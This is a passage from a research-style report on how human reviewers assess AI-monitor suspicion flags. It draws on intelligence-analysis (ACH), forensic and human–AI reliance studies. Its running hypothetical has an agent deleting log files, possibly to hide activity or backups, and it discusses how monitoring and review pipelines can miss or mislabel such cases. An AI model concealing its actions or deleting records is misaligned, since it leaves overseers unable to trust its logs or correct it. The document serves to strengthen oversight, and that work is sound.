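A Bayesian calculation gives a very different answer. The reviewer multiplies the percentages in each column and divides each product by the sum of all five products. This assumes that the explanations start out equally likely and that the pieces of evidence are independent once the explanation is known. The requested cleanup now comes first, at 47%, mainly because the instruction to clean up is five times as likely under that explanation as under any other. ACH's count leaves out this evidence because it supports an explanation and contradicts none.

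The count of minuses also leaves out base rates, so it stays the same however likely each explanation was at the start. If concealment started at 8% (the positive predictive value in the million-session example) and the other four explanations shared the rest equally, the evidence would reduce the probability of concealment to about 1%.

Heuer calls the count "only a rough ranking" and insists that the analyst should make the decision rather than defer to the matrix. He also suggests replacing the marks with probabilities like those in the table, which would give a reviewer the numbers needed for the Bayesian calculation.

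The sixth step is useful with either method. The surviving backups are evidence against concealment only if the agent could have deleted them. If it had no permission to delete them, their survival would be just as likely under concealment as under the other explanations. The Bayesian probability of concealment would then rise from 3% to 9%, while in ACH's ranking concealment would lose its only minus and move from joint last to joint first. The reviewer should also ask who produced each piece of evidence. The agent wrote the notes about the full disk, so it could have invented that excuse.

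Many analysts use a double minus for strong inconsistency, which creates another problem. Mandel and colleagues imagine three analysts who agree that five pieces of evidence count mildly against explanation A and three count more strongly against B. All three analysts give A five minuses, but they give B six, five and three respectively, because they differ on how strong evidence must be to deserve a double minus. The first would therefore rank A as more likely, the second would rank the two equally, and the third would rank B as more likely, even though they agree about the evidence.

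### How biased analysts are without it

ACH is meant to counter confirmation bias, so its value depends partly on how much of that bias analysts have. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) describes an earlier experiment by Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner in which pairs of army intelligence analysts predicted the route of an enemy attack. New reports supported the two most likely routes equally, yet the analysts tended to become more confident in the route they had chosen first. They usually recognised when a report contradicted their choice, but they gave such reports less weight than supporting ones and sometimes took them for deception.

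More recent results are less worrying. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, examined the written work of British analysts who had no training in ACH. Of the 20 whose method they could identify, 16 counted evidence both for and against each explanation, and four counted just the supporting evidence. Among 62 Dutch military analysts and cadets who did similar exercises, about two-thirds weighed both kinds of evidence and a fifth relied only on supporting evidence.

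These exercises supplied all the evidence and did not suggest a preferred answer. The army analysts, by contrast, had committed to a route before the new reports arrived, which is closer to the position of a reviewer who has read a flag. *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, a meta-analysis of experiments on how the order of information affects belief, finds no compelling evidence that confirmation bias affects intelligence analysis differently from other work. That gives some reason to apply findings about analysts to reviewers, and vice versa.

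### An explosion on a battleship

Cheikes and colleagues tested whether ACH reduces confirmation bias (published in a journal as Lehner et al., 2008). They asked 24 employees of a research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts, to investigate the 1989 explosion aboard the battleship USS Iowa. The three possible causes were a crewman ramming powder into a gun too hard, a spark from friction, and a bomb planted by the gun's captain.

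Participants received 60 pieces of evidence in four batches. The first two batches favoured the ramming and the bomb. Later evidence weakened both, and the researchers judged that the full set counted least against friction. Twelve participants filled in an ACH matrix as they read, and the other 12 filled one in only after reading everything.

ACH did not significantly change how far participants moved away from the explanation they first favoured. In both groups, participants who already believed an explanation gave more weight to later evidence for it. They seldom mistook evidence against an explanation for evidence in its favour. Like the army analysts, they understood what the evidence meant but gave it too little weight when it contradicted what they believed.

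The only encouraging result came from people who had never worked as analysts. The correlation between their confidence in an explanation and their ratings of the next evidence for it was 0.77 without ACH and 0.19 with it. Among experienced analysts, the correlation was 0.18 without ACH and 0.30 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These comparisons involve groups of only five and seven people, so they are weak evidence that ACH helps beginners. The experiment also couldn't measure accuracy, because nobody has conclusively established what caused the explosion.

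### Fifty British analysts

Two of the papers most often cited against ACH report the same trial. Mandel and colleagues analysed the participants' final answers, and Dhami and colleagues analysed their written work. The participants were 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. Half of them, chosen at random, received a half-day of ACH training from their organisation and then used the technique. The others were trained afterwards.

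Each analyst had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, which ranged from 5% to 45%, and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language or having a job, were in each tribe. They also knew which of these characteristics the man had. If the characteristics are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives probabilities of 46%, 31%, 15% and 8% for the four tribes.

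| Measure | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Used all 12 pieces of evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how diagnostic the evidence was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
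| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Average error in the four probabilities | 26 points | 21 points |
| Average sum of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |

ACH led the analysts to use more of the evidence and think more about which of it mattered, but they neglected the base rates. The differences in the first five rows are statistically significant.

The last three rows measure accuracy and coherence (whether the probabilities add up to 100%). ACH improved none of them. The group without it did slightly better on the last two, though chance could explain both differences. Random guessing would have produced an average error of 33 points, so neither group did well, even though the problem contained all the information needed to solve it.

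The analysts who used ACH were also much better at judging which characteristics were useful. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 in the other group. But the ACH analysts whose ratings were most accurate estimated probabilities no more accurately than the rest of their group. Mandel and colleagues suggest that analysts learn about the evidence by working through the matrix one piece at a time, but are left with a poor rule for combining it.

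Only five of the 25 analysts counted just the inconsistent evidence, as ACH requires, while 19 added up the evidence on both sides. Counting both sides is sound, because ignoring the consistent evidence throws away useful information, but it means the trial tested what analysts do after being taught ACH, which can differ a lot from what Heuer prescribed.

The comparison may also understate the technique's benefits. The researchers told the group without ACH to consider all the explanations, name the most diagnostic evidence and say why they had rejected the alternatives. Fourteen of these analysts drew a matrix in ACH's layout without being asked. The trial therefore compared ACH with a short set of instructions that contained several of its main ideas. A reviewer who normally writes one line in a ticket might gain more from either ACH or the short instructions.

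### Later tests

Other experiments have not found much benefit. In a scenario based on the search for Iraqi weapons, the version of ACH that Britain's Cabinet Office taught to the intelligence community did not significantly reduce the share of people who showed confirmation bias, though the groups were small. When 191 law students investigated a suspect, those trained in ACH and those who had only read about cognitive bias chose similar questions and gave similar ratings of guilt. Both groups already preferred questions that might clear the suspect, and only about a third of the students trained in ACH used its matrix.

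The matrix's layout may be part of the problem. In an exercise with 161 students and staff at a British university, most people who saw the explanations across the top, as in ACH, chose the answer favoured by counting only supporting evidence, while most who saw them down the side did not. Listing the explanations down the side puts the evidence for and against each one on a single line, which may be easier to read. The exercise does not show whether this helps people weigh both sides or leads them to count only the contrary evidence.

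### What did make the answers more accurate

After the analysts had finished, Mandel and colleagues improved their answers, first by correcting probabilities that did not add up to 100%. Suppose a reviewer of the log files gives concealment 30%, the requested cleanup 45%, the purge 45%, and the other two explanations 15% each. These total 150%, so dividing each by 1.5 gives 20%, 30%, 30%, 10% and 10%. Mandel and colleagues mainly used a slightly more complicated method, which finds the set of probabilities closest to the original answers that adds up to 100%. It reduced the average error from 23 points to 15. Simple division worked a little better on this problem, reducing the error to 13.

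Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts then brought the error down to 9 points, a total reduction of 61%. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first two or three analysts, so a company would not need a large panel.

Averaging random answers reduced their error by a similar amount, so some of this improvement does not depend on what the analysts knew. Extreme guesses cancel out, and the average settles near 25% for each tribe. But averaging also helped to put the tribes in the right order, and only the analysts' answers showed this effect. The analysts therefore knew something about which tribes were more likely, and combining their answers made that knowledge easier to see.

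Averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares. If three reviewers have all read the flag "possible attempt to hide activity" and each rates concealment 20 points too high, their average will also be 20 points too high. To avoid this, they would need to form their first judgments independently of each other and of the flag.

### The defenders' replies

Supporters of ACH can fairly object that half a day is not long to learn an eight-step procedure, especially since most of the analysts did not follow its main rule. Cheikes and colleagues gave their participants even less preparation, emailing them a tutorial and asking them to finish everything in one sitting of about two hours. But the British analysts' course was their organisation's normal training, so the trial was a fair test of what analysts learn in practice. A company would probably give its reviewers no more training than that.

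Another objection is that real intelligence problems don't come with exact percentages and a complete list of explanations. Mandel and colleagues accept this but see no reason why ACH should help with a messy problem if it doesn't help with a tidy one. That reply is only partly convincing, because ACH is supposed to make people think of explanations they would otherwise miss, and this benefit could not appear in a trial where every analyst received the same four explanations. It might appear in the log-file case, where a reviewer has to think of the automatic purge as a possible explanation.

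*Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence* (Pirolli, 2006) cites a test in which six US naval reservists solved one problem in their usual way and another with Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) software. They explored more explanations with the software and expected it to make their reports more thorough. The test was too small to establish much, and it did not show that the extra explanations led to better answers.

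Heuer also values the matrix as a record. Another person can see what the analyst considered, and two people who reach different conclusions can find the row they disagree on. This could be very useful for reviewing agents, where people often disagree about the same log. If one reviewer thinks the surviving backups clear the agent and another thinks they are irrelevant, they can check whether the agent had permission to delete them. If each had written only a one-line verdict, they would not see that this was where they disagreed.

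However, the record is useful only if it reflects the analyst's reasoning, and nine of the 25 analysts who used ACH reached conclusions that did not match their matrices. Heuer advises adding whatever is missing until the matrix and the judgment agree. A manager could enforce this by sending back any ticket in which the two differ, but some reviewers might then change the marks to fit their verdict.

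ACH may also help groups work together, though Pirolli reports mixed results. Teams whose members began with different views showed less confirmation bias than like-minded teams, but no less bias than people working alone. The effort of coordinating seems to have cancelled any further advantage.

### Devil's advocacy and key assumptions checks

In devil's advocacy, one person argues against the group's favoured conclusion, whether or not they believe the argument. For the log files, a colleague might make the best case that the agent was only tidying up. This is simpler than ACH because it needs no matrix and targets the explanation the flag suggested.

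The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people argue against their own views. Dhami and colleagues cite work by Lord, Lepper and Preston, who asked people to imagine how they would have responded if the same evidence had supported the opposite conclusion. This made them less likely to dismiss evidence they disagreed with. O'Brien's students also became less biased after explaining how their suspect might be innocent. An assigned advocate may be less effective, because colleagues know that the person is playing a part and can ignore the argument. A company could also have someone argue each side of a case before the reviewer decides.

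A key assumptions check lists the beliefs that a conclusion depends on and how sure the analyst is of each. MacEachin promoted a version called "linchpin analysis" at the CIA, and ACH's sixth step is similar. In the log-file example, asking whether the agent could have deleted the backups tripled the estimated probability of concealment.

In the British trial, ACH made analysts far more likely to test their assumptions, but their answers were no more accurate. This is weak evidence against the technique, because the problem had few doubtful assumptions to find. The researchers had told the analysts that a truth serum guaranteed that the captured man's answers were true. Flags contain more assumptions that might be wrong, such as the assumption that the deleted files were logs, and a reviewer can often check one by opening a single record.

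### The cost of a matrix for every flag

Pirolli timed 25 students in an intelligence class at the US Naval Postgraduate School as they built ACH matrices. A small case took an average of about 40 minutes and a larger one about 70. The deadlines were 45 and 75 minutes, so some students might have taken longer without them. Special software made the work feel easier but did not make it significantly faster, and its users considered no more evidence or explanations than students using paper.

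Forty minutes is about 12 times as long as the median Google analyst spent comparing summaries of a security incident. At forty minutes each, the 1,090 flags in the million-session example would take about 730 hours to review. Anthropic's 10,000 flags a week in February 2026 would have needed nearly 170 full-time reviewers. But the 50 or so transcripts a week that a researcher at the company later read in full would take about 33 hours, slightly less than one person's working week.

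Reviewers therefore have time for ACH only on cases that have passed through the filters or that they escalate. Heuer didn't intend it for every judgment, and says practised analysts can usually work its main ideas into their ordinary thinking. For most flags, a reviewer could write down two other explanations and open the record most likely to tell them apart. In the log-file case, this would take a few minutes and would probably lead the reviewer to the disk record or the user's prompt.

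### When a machine writes the list

A company could save time by having a language model list the explanations. Heuer notes that people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities, and the experiments with doctors suggest that a machine's list can bring more of them to mind. A list of five explanations should also anchor a reviewer less than a single accusation.

But the list of explanations could also anchor the reviewer. If the model that raised the flag also writes the list, both may contain the same mistake. A monitor that mistook temporary copies for logs, for example, is unlikely to list that error as a possible explanation. The reviewer may assume the list is complete, and scoring the listed explanations carefully won't reveal one that is missing. The developers who started from a machine's code review kept most of its comments and tended to look in the same places as each other,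 which suggests that reviewers would seldom add much to the list.

How the machine divides up the explanations could also influence the verdict. People usually assign a possibility a higher total probability when it is split into several items, which psychologists call the unpacking effect. Mandel and colleagues cite experiments in which undergraduates estimated the chance of a terrorist attack. The students' estimates for attacks by al-Qaeda and by other groups added up to 2.4 times their estimate for an attack of any kind. The British analysts' probabilities of 154% and 177% are examples of this effect.

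If a reviewer's list of explanations has three entries for concealment ("hid a mistake", "hid a theft" and "hid tampering") but only one for "routine cleanup", concealment could seem more likely, even if every entry is reasonable. Adjusting the probabilities to add up to 100% would not fix this, because concealment would still have three entries. The reviewer could partly avoid the problem by first estimating the chance that the agent was hiding anything, and then considering what it might have hidden.

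If the model also fills in the marks, the reviewer is again checking a machine's verdict, spread over 20 cells. It would be safer for reviewers to write their own list before seeing the machine's additions. However, the general practitioners in Kostopoulou and colleagues' experiment gained little from suggestions they received after making a diagnosis.

The ACH trials described here can't establish whether ACH would make a reviewer less likely to accept a false flag. Participants judged questions about tribes, suspects, weapons programmes and an exploding gun, and they had no machine-generated flags or AI agent logs to assess. A direct test would give reviewers the same flagged cases with and without the matrix.

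## Changing what the reviewer sees, and when

ACH changes how a reviewer reasons. It requires training and takes about 40 minutes even for a small case. A company can instead change the message's wording, what it leaves out and when it arrives. Software can make most of these changes to every flag at little cost. But a message that influences the reviewer less may also contain less useful information.

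### The evidence before the suspicion

In a forensic procedure called linear sequential unmasking, an examiner comparing fingerprints studies the crime-scene print alone and writes down its features before seeing the suspect's print. The FBI's examiners reasoned partly in the other direction when they found features of Brandon Mayfield's print in the blurred print from Madrid. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI laboratory later put more emphasis on working in a fixed order, partly because of that case.

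An earlier version of the procedure let examiners change their first analysis as much as they liked after seeing the suspect's print, provided they documented the changes. Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, object that documentation makes bias easier to see but doesn't prevent it. They suggest capping the number of changes, or letting examiners add features but not remove them. Examiners could also record their confidence in the first analysis. They could then revise tentative judgments fairly freely, but for confident ones the laboratory could either require a colleague to review any change blind or forbid changes altogether.

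In 2021, Dror and Kukucka extended the procedure to other kinds of information. Experts start with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant material, as *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) presents a worksheet for doing this in casework. The three criteria can conflict. For example, an agent's own account of why it deleted files is highly relevant but not objective.

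When a monitor flags an agent, the log corresponds to the crime-scene print and the monitor's accusation to the suspect's print. The reviewer would read the commands, the user's request and the disk record, write down how likely concealment seems, and only then see the monitor's flag, "possible attempt to hide activity". Anthropic's reviewers did the reverse when they started from the summaries that Sumers and colleagues describe.

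The procedure is harder to apply to logs than to fingerprints. An examiner has one print to study, but a reviewer might have to search three hundred commands to find the deletion. The message therefore has to include the location, which already singles out the deletion. The reviewer also knows that every case in the queue is there because a machine flagged it. A company could mix in unflagged sessions so that reviewers can't assume this, but if those made up half the queue, reviewers would have twice as many sessions to read.

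It is also unclear how much changing the order of information helps. *Bias is persistent* (Oberlader and Verschuere, 2025) tested this on 308 people, most of whom had no experience of assessing offenders. Participants applied a standard risk scale to a fictitious man convicted of rape. One group saw only the information the scale required, another also saw irrelevant details from the start, and a third saw those details only after completing the scale. Everyone then learned the correct score, which put the man at below-average risk, and said how closely their own assessment would follow it.

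The irrelevant details led people to depart further from the score, and delaying those details didn't help. The data were about six times as likely if the delay had no effect as if it had one. Kukucka and Quigley-McBride replied that the procedure calls for experts never to see irrelevant information. In *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) answer that risk assessors get little guidance on which information to consider and therefore often use irrelevant details. They accept that they tested only the order of information and not the other parts of the procedure, such as documenting each change of mind.

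A suspicion flag is relevant, so the reply about irrelevant information doesn't resolve the question for reviewers. Like the participants, they would make their final judgment after seeing everything. Delaying the flag may still be worthwhile because it leaves a record of what the reviewer thought before seeing it. Telling reviewers to disregard the flag would probably do less. Oberlader and Verschuere cite a meta-analysis, covering 8,474 people, in which inadmissible evidence influenced jurors' verdicts even after they were told to ignore it.

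### Deciding before seeing the advice

A company could also make reviewers commit to a verdict before the machine's advice appears. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, an interruption that makes people think a decision through instead of relying on habit. Medical checklists are an older example.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had 199 online workers look at photographs of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested replacements but misidentified the ingredient to remove in a quarter of the meals. In the ordinary designs, people saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. In the forcing designs, they had to make their own decision first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the suggestion, depending on the design.

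| Choosing the ingredient to remove | Advice at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | 64% | 48% | – |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance by a quarter, but when the AI was wrong, people using them still did much worse than people with no AI. Overall accuracy across the meals didn't improve either. Judging by the averages, people in the forcing designs did slightly worse when the AI was right, at roughly 67% against 72%, though the gap could be chance. The results combine all three forcing designs, which did not differ significantly from each other, so they don't show that deciding first works better than a delay.

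People rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale. They also trusted the AI and liked the system a little less, but chance could explain both differences. The people who trusted the AI most did worst when it was wrong, so a company that chose its review software based on what reviewers liked could end up with the design that misled them most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more from forcing than people who don't. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much interruption can increase mental load and make people perform worse.

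Suppose the same changes in accuracy applied to the 1,090 flags in the million-session example. Reviewers would judge about 190 more of the false flags correctly, but miss four or five more of the 90 real problems. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false accusation, the company would be worse off. The meal experiment is far too different from log review to predict these numbers, but it shows why a company should measure how accurately reviewers judge true flags as well as false ones.

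Other tests of judging first have had mixed results. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which people were about equally accurate whether they or the AI went first. In studies of radiologists, those who judged first used the AI's advice less, even though it was more accurate than they were. A reviewer who has already written "routine cleanup" might likewise resist a correct flag.

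A first judgment also gives little protection to someone who is only guessing. In the face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues, people answered alone before they saw the machine's answer, and those who had guessed still switched to its wrong answers a third of the time. Reviewers may often be guessing when a log is long and technical.

### Arguments for both answers

Reading machine-written arguments for both answers to a question might make it easier for people to doubt the answer the machine favors. *Confirmation bias: A challenge for scalable oversight* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 192 people recruited online. Each answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, first unaided and then again after questioning a language model. When asked directly, the model had answered three of the four questions correctly. Half of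 the participants also read arguments for both answers, written by a language model, before questioning the model.

Participants who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the rest and 75% for the model alone. The difference between the two groups could easily be chance. But the arguments did reduce the model's influence. On average, the odds that participants gave to its answer rose about threefold if they had read both arguments and fivefold if they hadn't. Those who had read both were also more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison in advance.

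However, people who had read both arguments gave less accurate probabilities overall. The other group put more confidence in the model, which was usually right. This could reverse with suspicion flags, because most of them may be false. A reviewer who learned to doubt them would then give more accurate probabilities, as long as they didn't also dismiss the few that were right.

The second experiment gave people much more time. 106 freelancers, each paid at least $840, answered 48 similar questions over several weeks. They gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, which were right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes per question on online research. Half of them also had a list of points to check that GPT-4 had written. The list didn't help, and in the first of two waves the people who had it did slightly worse. Experts thought only about 40% of its suggestions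 were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong. This also happened in the second wave, when each correct answer earned a $15 bonus. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the claims in an answer. A reviewer could make the same mistake by confirming that the log directory is gone and taking this as support for concealment. But honest research may tend to mislead people on the same questions GPT-4 got wrong, so confirmation bias is not the only possible cause.

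Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer and were right 73% of the time, about the same as those who had GPT-4's help. Two of the ten scored higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two scored lower than almost all of the 106. Ten people are too few to show that the advice was useless, but the result suggests that a company should check how well its reviewers do without the monitor's summary.

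A summary of the deleted log files could also mislead if it presented arguments for both guilt and innocence. Reviewers may take two arguments of equal length to mean that both verdicts are equally likely, when only 8% of flags are right. A language model can write a persuasive case even for a weak position. There are also several possible innocent explanations, so a reviewer who read a good argument that someone had requested the cleanup might still not think of the automatic purge.

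### Evidence for each explanation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes that machines stop giving verdicts. He compares two friends who are both good at making decisions. Bluster always tells you what to do and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. Most decision software behaves like Bluster, and Miller argues it should behave more like Prudence.

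His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It narrows seven possible diagnoses to three, and the doctor chooses which of them to examine. For one type of skin cancer, it might list the lesion's location, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence in favour, and its itchiness and uneven shape as evidence against. This is close to ACH, except that the machine supplies the evidence and the doctor decides which explanations to examine.

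Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which the best decisions came from those who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Trainees who fixed on one explanation did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. Miller therefore doesn't think people should avoid forming an early opinion. If the same is true of reviewers, a flag that suggests concealment does harm mainly by giving them no reason to test that suggestion.

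Le and colleagues tested the idea on 302 people, who judged whether 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw a model's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the evidence for and against all three prices, with no prediction. The study measured evidence as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so a positive number supported a price and a negative one counted against it.

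When the model was wrong, 74% of answers in the first group matched its prediction, compared with 53% in the second. When the model was right, 18% of answers in the first group and 24% in the second differed from its prediction. People who saw evidence for all three prices also gave somewhat more accurate probabilities and took no longer.

The model was wrong on half of the houses, which favored the new design. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the figures imply that hiding the prediction helps only when the model is wrong at least a quarter of the time. Many suspicion flags would be wrong that often. But the evidence could also mislead. For one house, all the evidence pointed to a medium price, and everyone who saw it in a follow-up experiment chose medium, although the true price was high. A monitor that mistook temporary copies for logs would likewise produce misleading evidence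 about every explanation.

An agent's log is a harder problem than house prices because someone first has to think of the possible explanations. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool of this kind for skin-cancer images, but there is still little evidence that it would help experts. Miller expects the approach to demand more mental effort and recommends it for important, infrequent decisions. By that standard, it would not suit most of a monitor's flags, but it could suit the few cases that might lead a company to shut an agent down.

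### Whether explanations help

Engineers often try to reduce over-reliance by having the machine explain its advice, so that people can spot faulty reasoning. The evidence for this is mostly discouraging. Le and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that explanations make people more likely to accept advice whether or not it is correct. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people seldom study each explanation and instead treat its presence as a sign that the machine is competent. Miller cites research in which people felt they understood a system better after reading explanations that contained no useful information.

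Some studies have found that explanations help, and Miller points out that many of the negative results come from members of the public with little at stake. An expert who would lose something by being wrong may read an explanation more carefully. The experiment with meals can't show whether explanations help, because everyone who saw the AI's advice also saw an explanation.

A triage summary is a kind of explanation. "Possible attempt to hide activity, because the deletion followed a failed test" sounds better supported than the label alone, but gives a reviewer little to check. An explanation should be more useful if it points to a record that could prove the monitor wrong. For the log files, the summary could include a link to the user's request and a note that the monitor had not read it.

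### Hiding scores, shuffling the queue and neutral wording

The easiest change a company could make is to leave something out, such as the monitor's score. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* found that random scores altered how alike faces looked to participants but had no detectable effect on whom they accused, so the benefit of hiding scores may be small.

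Hiding the score can also deprive the reviewer of useful information. Suppose the higher-scoring half of the 1,090 flags contained 80 of the 90 real problems. A reviewer who knew this and could see the scores should start by assuming about a 15% chance that a high-scoring flag marks a real problem, and about 2% for a low-scoring one. Without the scores, they would have to assume about 8% for every flag. It would be better to reveal the score after the reviewer has recorded a first judgment.

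Shuffling the queue stops reviewers from learning that the cases at the top are the worst. It may not stop them from favouring whatever comes first, since fingerprint examiners' false matches clustered at the top of the list even when researchers had reordered some lists. But the machine's ranking would no longer determine which cases benefited or suffered from this. Shuffling can also delay urgent cases, and if reviewers can't finish the queue, some of the most dangerous ones will go unread. A company should therefore shuffle cases only with others of similar urgency.

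Neutral wording would replace "attempt to hide" with "files deleted". *Decision-making at the crime scene*, a review of research on crime-scene examiners, similarly calls for guidelines on neutral police briefings. It also recommends recording what investigators heard before they started. Dutch forensic team leaders admit that it is hard to keep an open mind once someone has labelled an incident as a particular type of crime.

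There is little direct evidence that neutral wording works for machine flags. The closest evidence is the study of triage notes in emergency departments, in which doctors ordered fewer tests for a lung clot when the note mentioned heart failure. It suggests that the benefit would come from leaving out the cause, and that a reassuring cause such as "routine cleanup", which isn't neutral either, could do as much harm as an accusing one.

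Neutral wording can also hide the strongest evidence. If the monitor had found a line where the agent wrote that nobody must see the logs, "files deleted" would be a dangerously incomplete summary. The message should then quote the line and say where it appears in the log, so the reviewer can judge what it means.

Withholding the flag completely would be worse. A reviewer who thought the session came from the company's ordinary traffic would start by assuming a 1 in 10,000 chance of a real problem instead of 8%, and would be right to demand much stronger evidence. Delaying the flag is also risky when an agent is still running, because the agent might delete the backups while the reviewer forms an independent opinion. A company can avoid this by pausing the agent first.

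### A second reviewer who doesn't know the first result

A second opinion is most useful when its errors are independent of the first reviewer's errors. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false flags. One reviewer would confirm 200 of the 1,000 false flags in the million-session example, but two independent reviewers would both confirm only 40. If the second reviewer knew the first verdict, adopted it half the time and judged independently otherwise, both would confirm 120.

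*Biased and Biasing* describes how such a dependence can make a court count evidence twice. A DNA analyst learns that an eyewitness has identified the suspect, which influences how the analyst reads an unclear sample. The court then treats the eyewitness and the analyst as having reached the same conclusion independently. A manager who reads "confirmed by two reviewers" could make the same mistake.

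Knowing an earlier result can also push people towards a finding of innocence. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites research on fingerprint examiners who had declared two prints a match. When they later heard that the match was a known error, they tended to change their answer to "no match" or "cannot decide". A second reviewer who hears that a colleague has dismissed a flag may likewise stop looking for a problem.

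If a company sends only confirmed cases for a second opinion, the second reviewer can guess that the first found the agent guilty, even when that verdict is hidden. To prevent this, the company would need to include some dismissed cases as well. The second reviewer should also start without the monitor's label, which could lead both reviewers to the same error. They will still share some errors because they read the same log.

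An evidence line-up can also disguise a suspicion, and *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes it as a possible safeguard for forensic examiners. The examiner has to pick the matching sample from a group that includes decoys. A second reviewer could receive five sessions in which log files disappeared and say which, if any, looked like concealment. This would take about five times as long, so it would suit only the most serious cases.

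If a company acts only when both reviewers agree, it will also miss more real problems. Of the 90 real problems, one reviewer who catches 90% would confirm 81, while two such reviewers working independently would both confirm only about 73. Sending disagreements to a third person would recover most of that loss but would require more reading.

### Rewriting the log-deletion summary

"Possible attempt to hide activity" tells the reviewer what to think without saying what happened. Even "the agent deleted its logs" assumes that the agent caused the deletion and that the files were logs, and the purge and the misreading by the monitor each contradict one of these. A better first message would be:

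> A directory that the monitor identified as logs disappeared at 14:32. The monitor read the agent's commands but not the user's request, the disk record, the test schedule or the directory listing.

Links to all five records would follow. The message would still direct attention to the deletion, but would also show the reviewer which records could contain something new. Nobody seems to have tested such a full sequence on reviewers of AI agents, so the following order combines safeguards from other fields.

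1. If the agent is still running and could do harm, staff pause it. The pause is a precaution and not a verdict.
2. The reviewer reads the new message and opens the linked records. The monitor's label and score stay hidden.
3. The reviewer writes down what happened, at least two explanations for it, the chance of a real problem and how confident they are.
4. The software shows evidence for and against each explanation the reviewer listed, and then suggests any that are missing.
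5. The software reveals "possible attempt to hide activity", the score and how often such flags have been right. The reviewer may change the estimate but has to name the new fact that justifies the change.
6. If the reviewer reverses a confident judgment or recommends action against the agent, a second reviewer starts again from step 2 without knowing the first result.

Suppose the reviewer finds the user's cleanup request and the full disk, and puts the chance of concealment at 3%. After seeing the monitor's label, they raise it to 40%. The label alone can't justify such a large change, because the monitor was reacting to a deletion the reviewer had already considered. The record from step 3 makes this easy to see. A large change might be reasonable if step 5 had instead showed that the monitor had found the same agent deleting logs in another session after a user told it not to.

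The new wording and the hidden label add no reading time, so a company could use them for every flag. Writing down a first judgment might add a minute or two. Setting out the evidence for each explanation and adding a second reviewer take much more time, and a company with thousands of flags a week would have to reserve them for the cases it was likely to act on.

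## How to test whether reviewers are judging for themselves

A company that has rewritten its flags still needs to find out whether its reviewers reach their own conclusions. It already knows how often they agree with the monitor, but that rate is weak evidence of independent judgment. If 95% of a monitor's flags are right, a reviewer who investigates every case perfectly will agree with 95% of them, while one who clicks "real problem" without reading anything will agree with 100%.

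An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), cites this as a reason to ask whether the officers were using their own judgment. Answering that question also requires a separate measure of how often VioGén was right.

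Frequent disagreement with the flags doesn't prove that reviewers are judging for themselves. In the million-session example, where 8% of flags are right, a reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would be correct 92% of the time. Reviewers may also agree with a system because their managers want them to. In Poland, some local managers discouraged or banned staff from overriding a system that sorted job seekers into categories.

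### Projected bombs and guns

One way to test reviewers is to seed their queue with cases whose answers are known. The best-documented use is in airports, where threat image projection adds pictures of bombs, guns and knives to X-ray images of passengers' bags. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to a 1964 discussion of radar operators and factory inspectors.

The software projects a threat into the images of 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and immediately learns whether the software added it. If it did, the screener checks the image again without the projected threat. If not, staff inspect the bag further. At many European airports, screeners who detect too few projected threats have to retrain and pass a test before they can resume screening.

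Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them rather than luck. Reaching a reliability of 0.7, the usual minimum, took about 100 projected threats per screener, and reaching 0.8, which they recommend before a score has consequences for anyone, took 214 on average.

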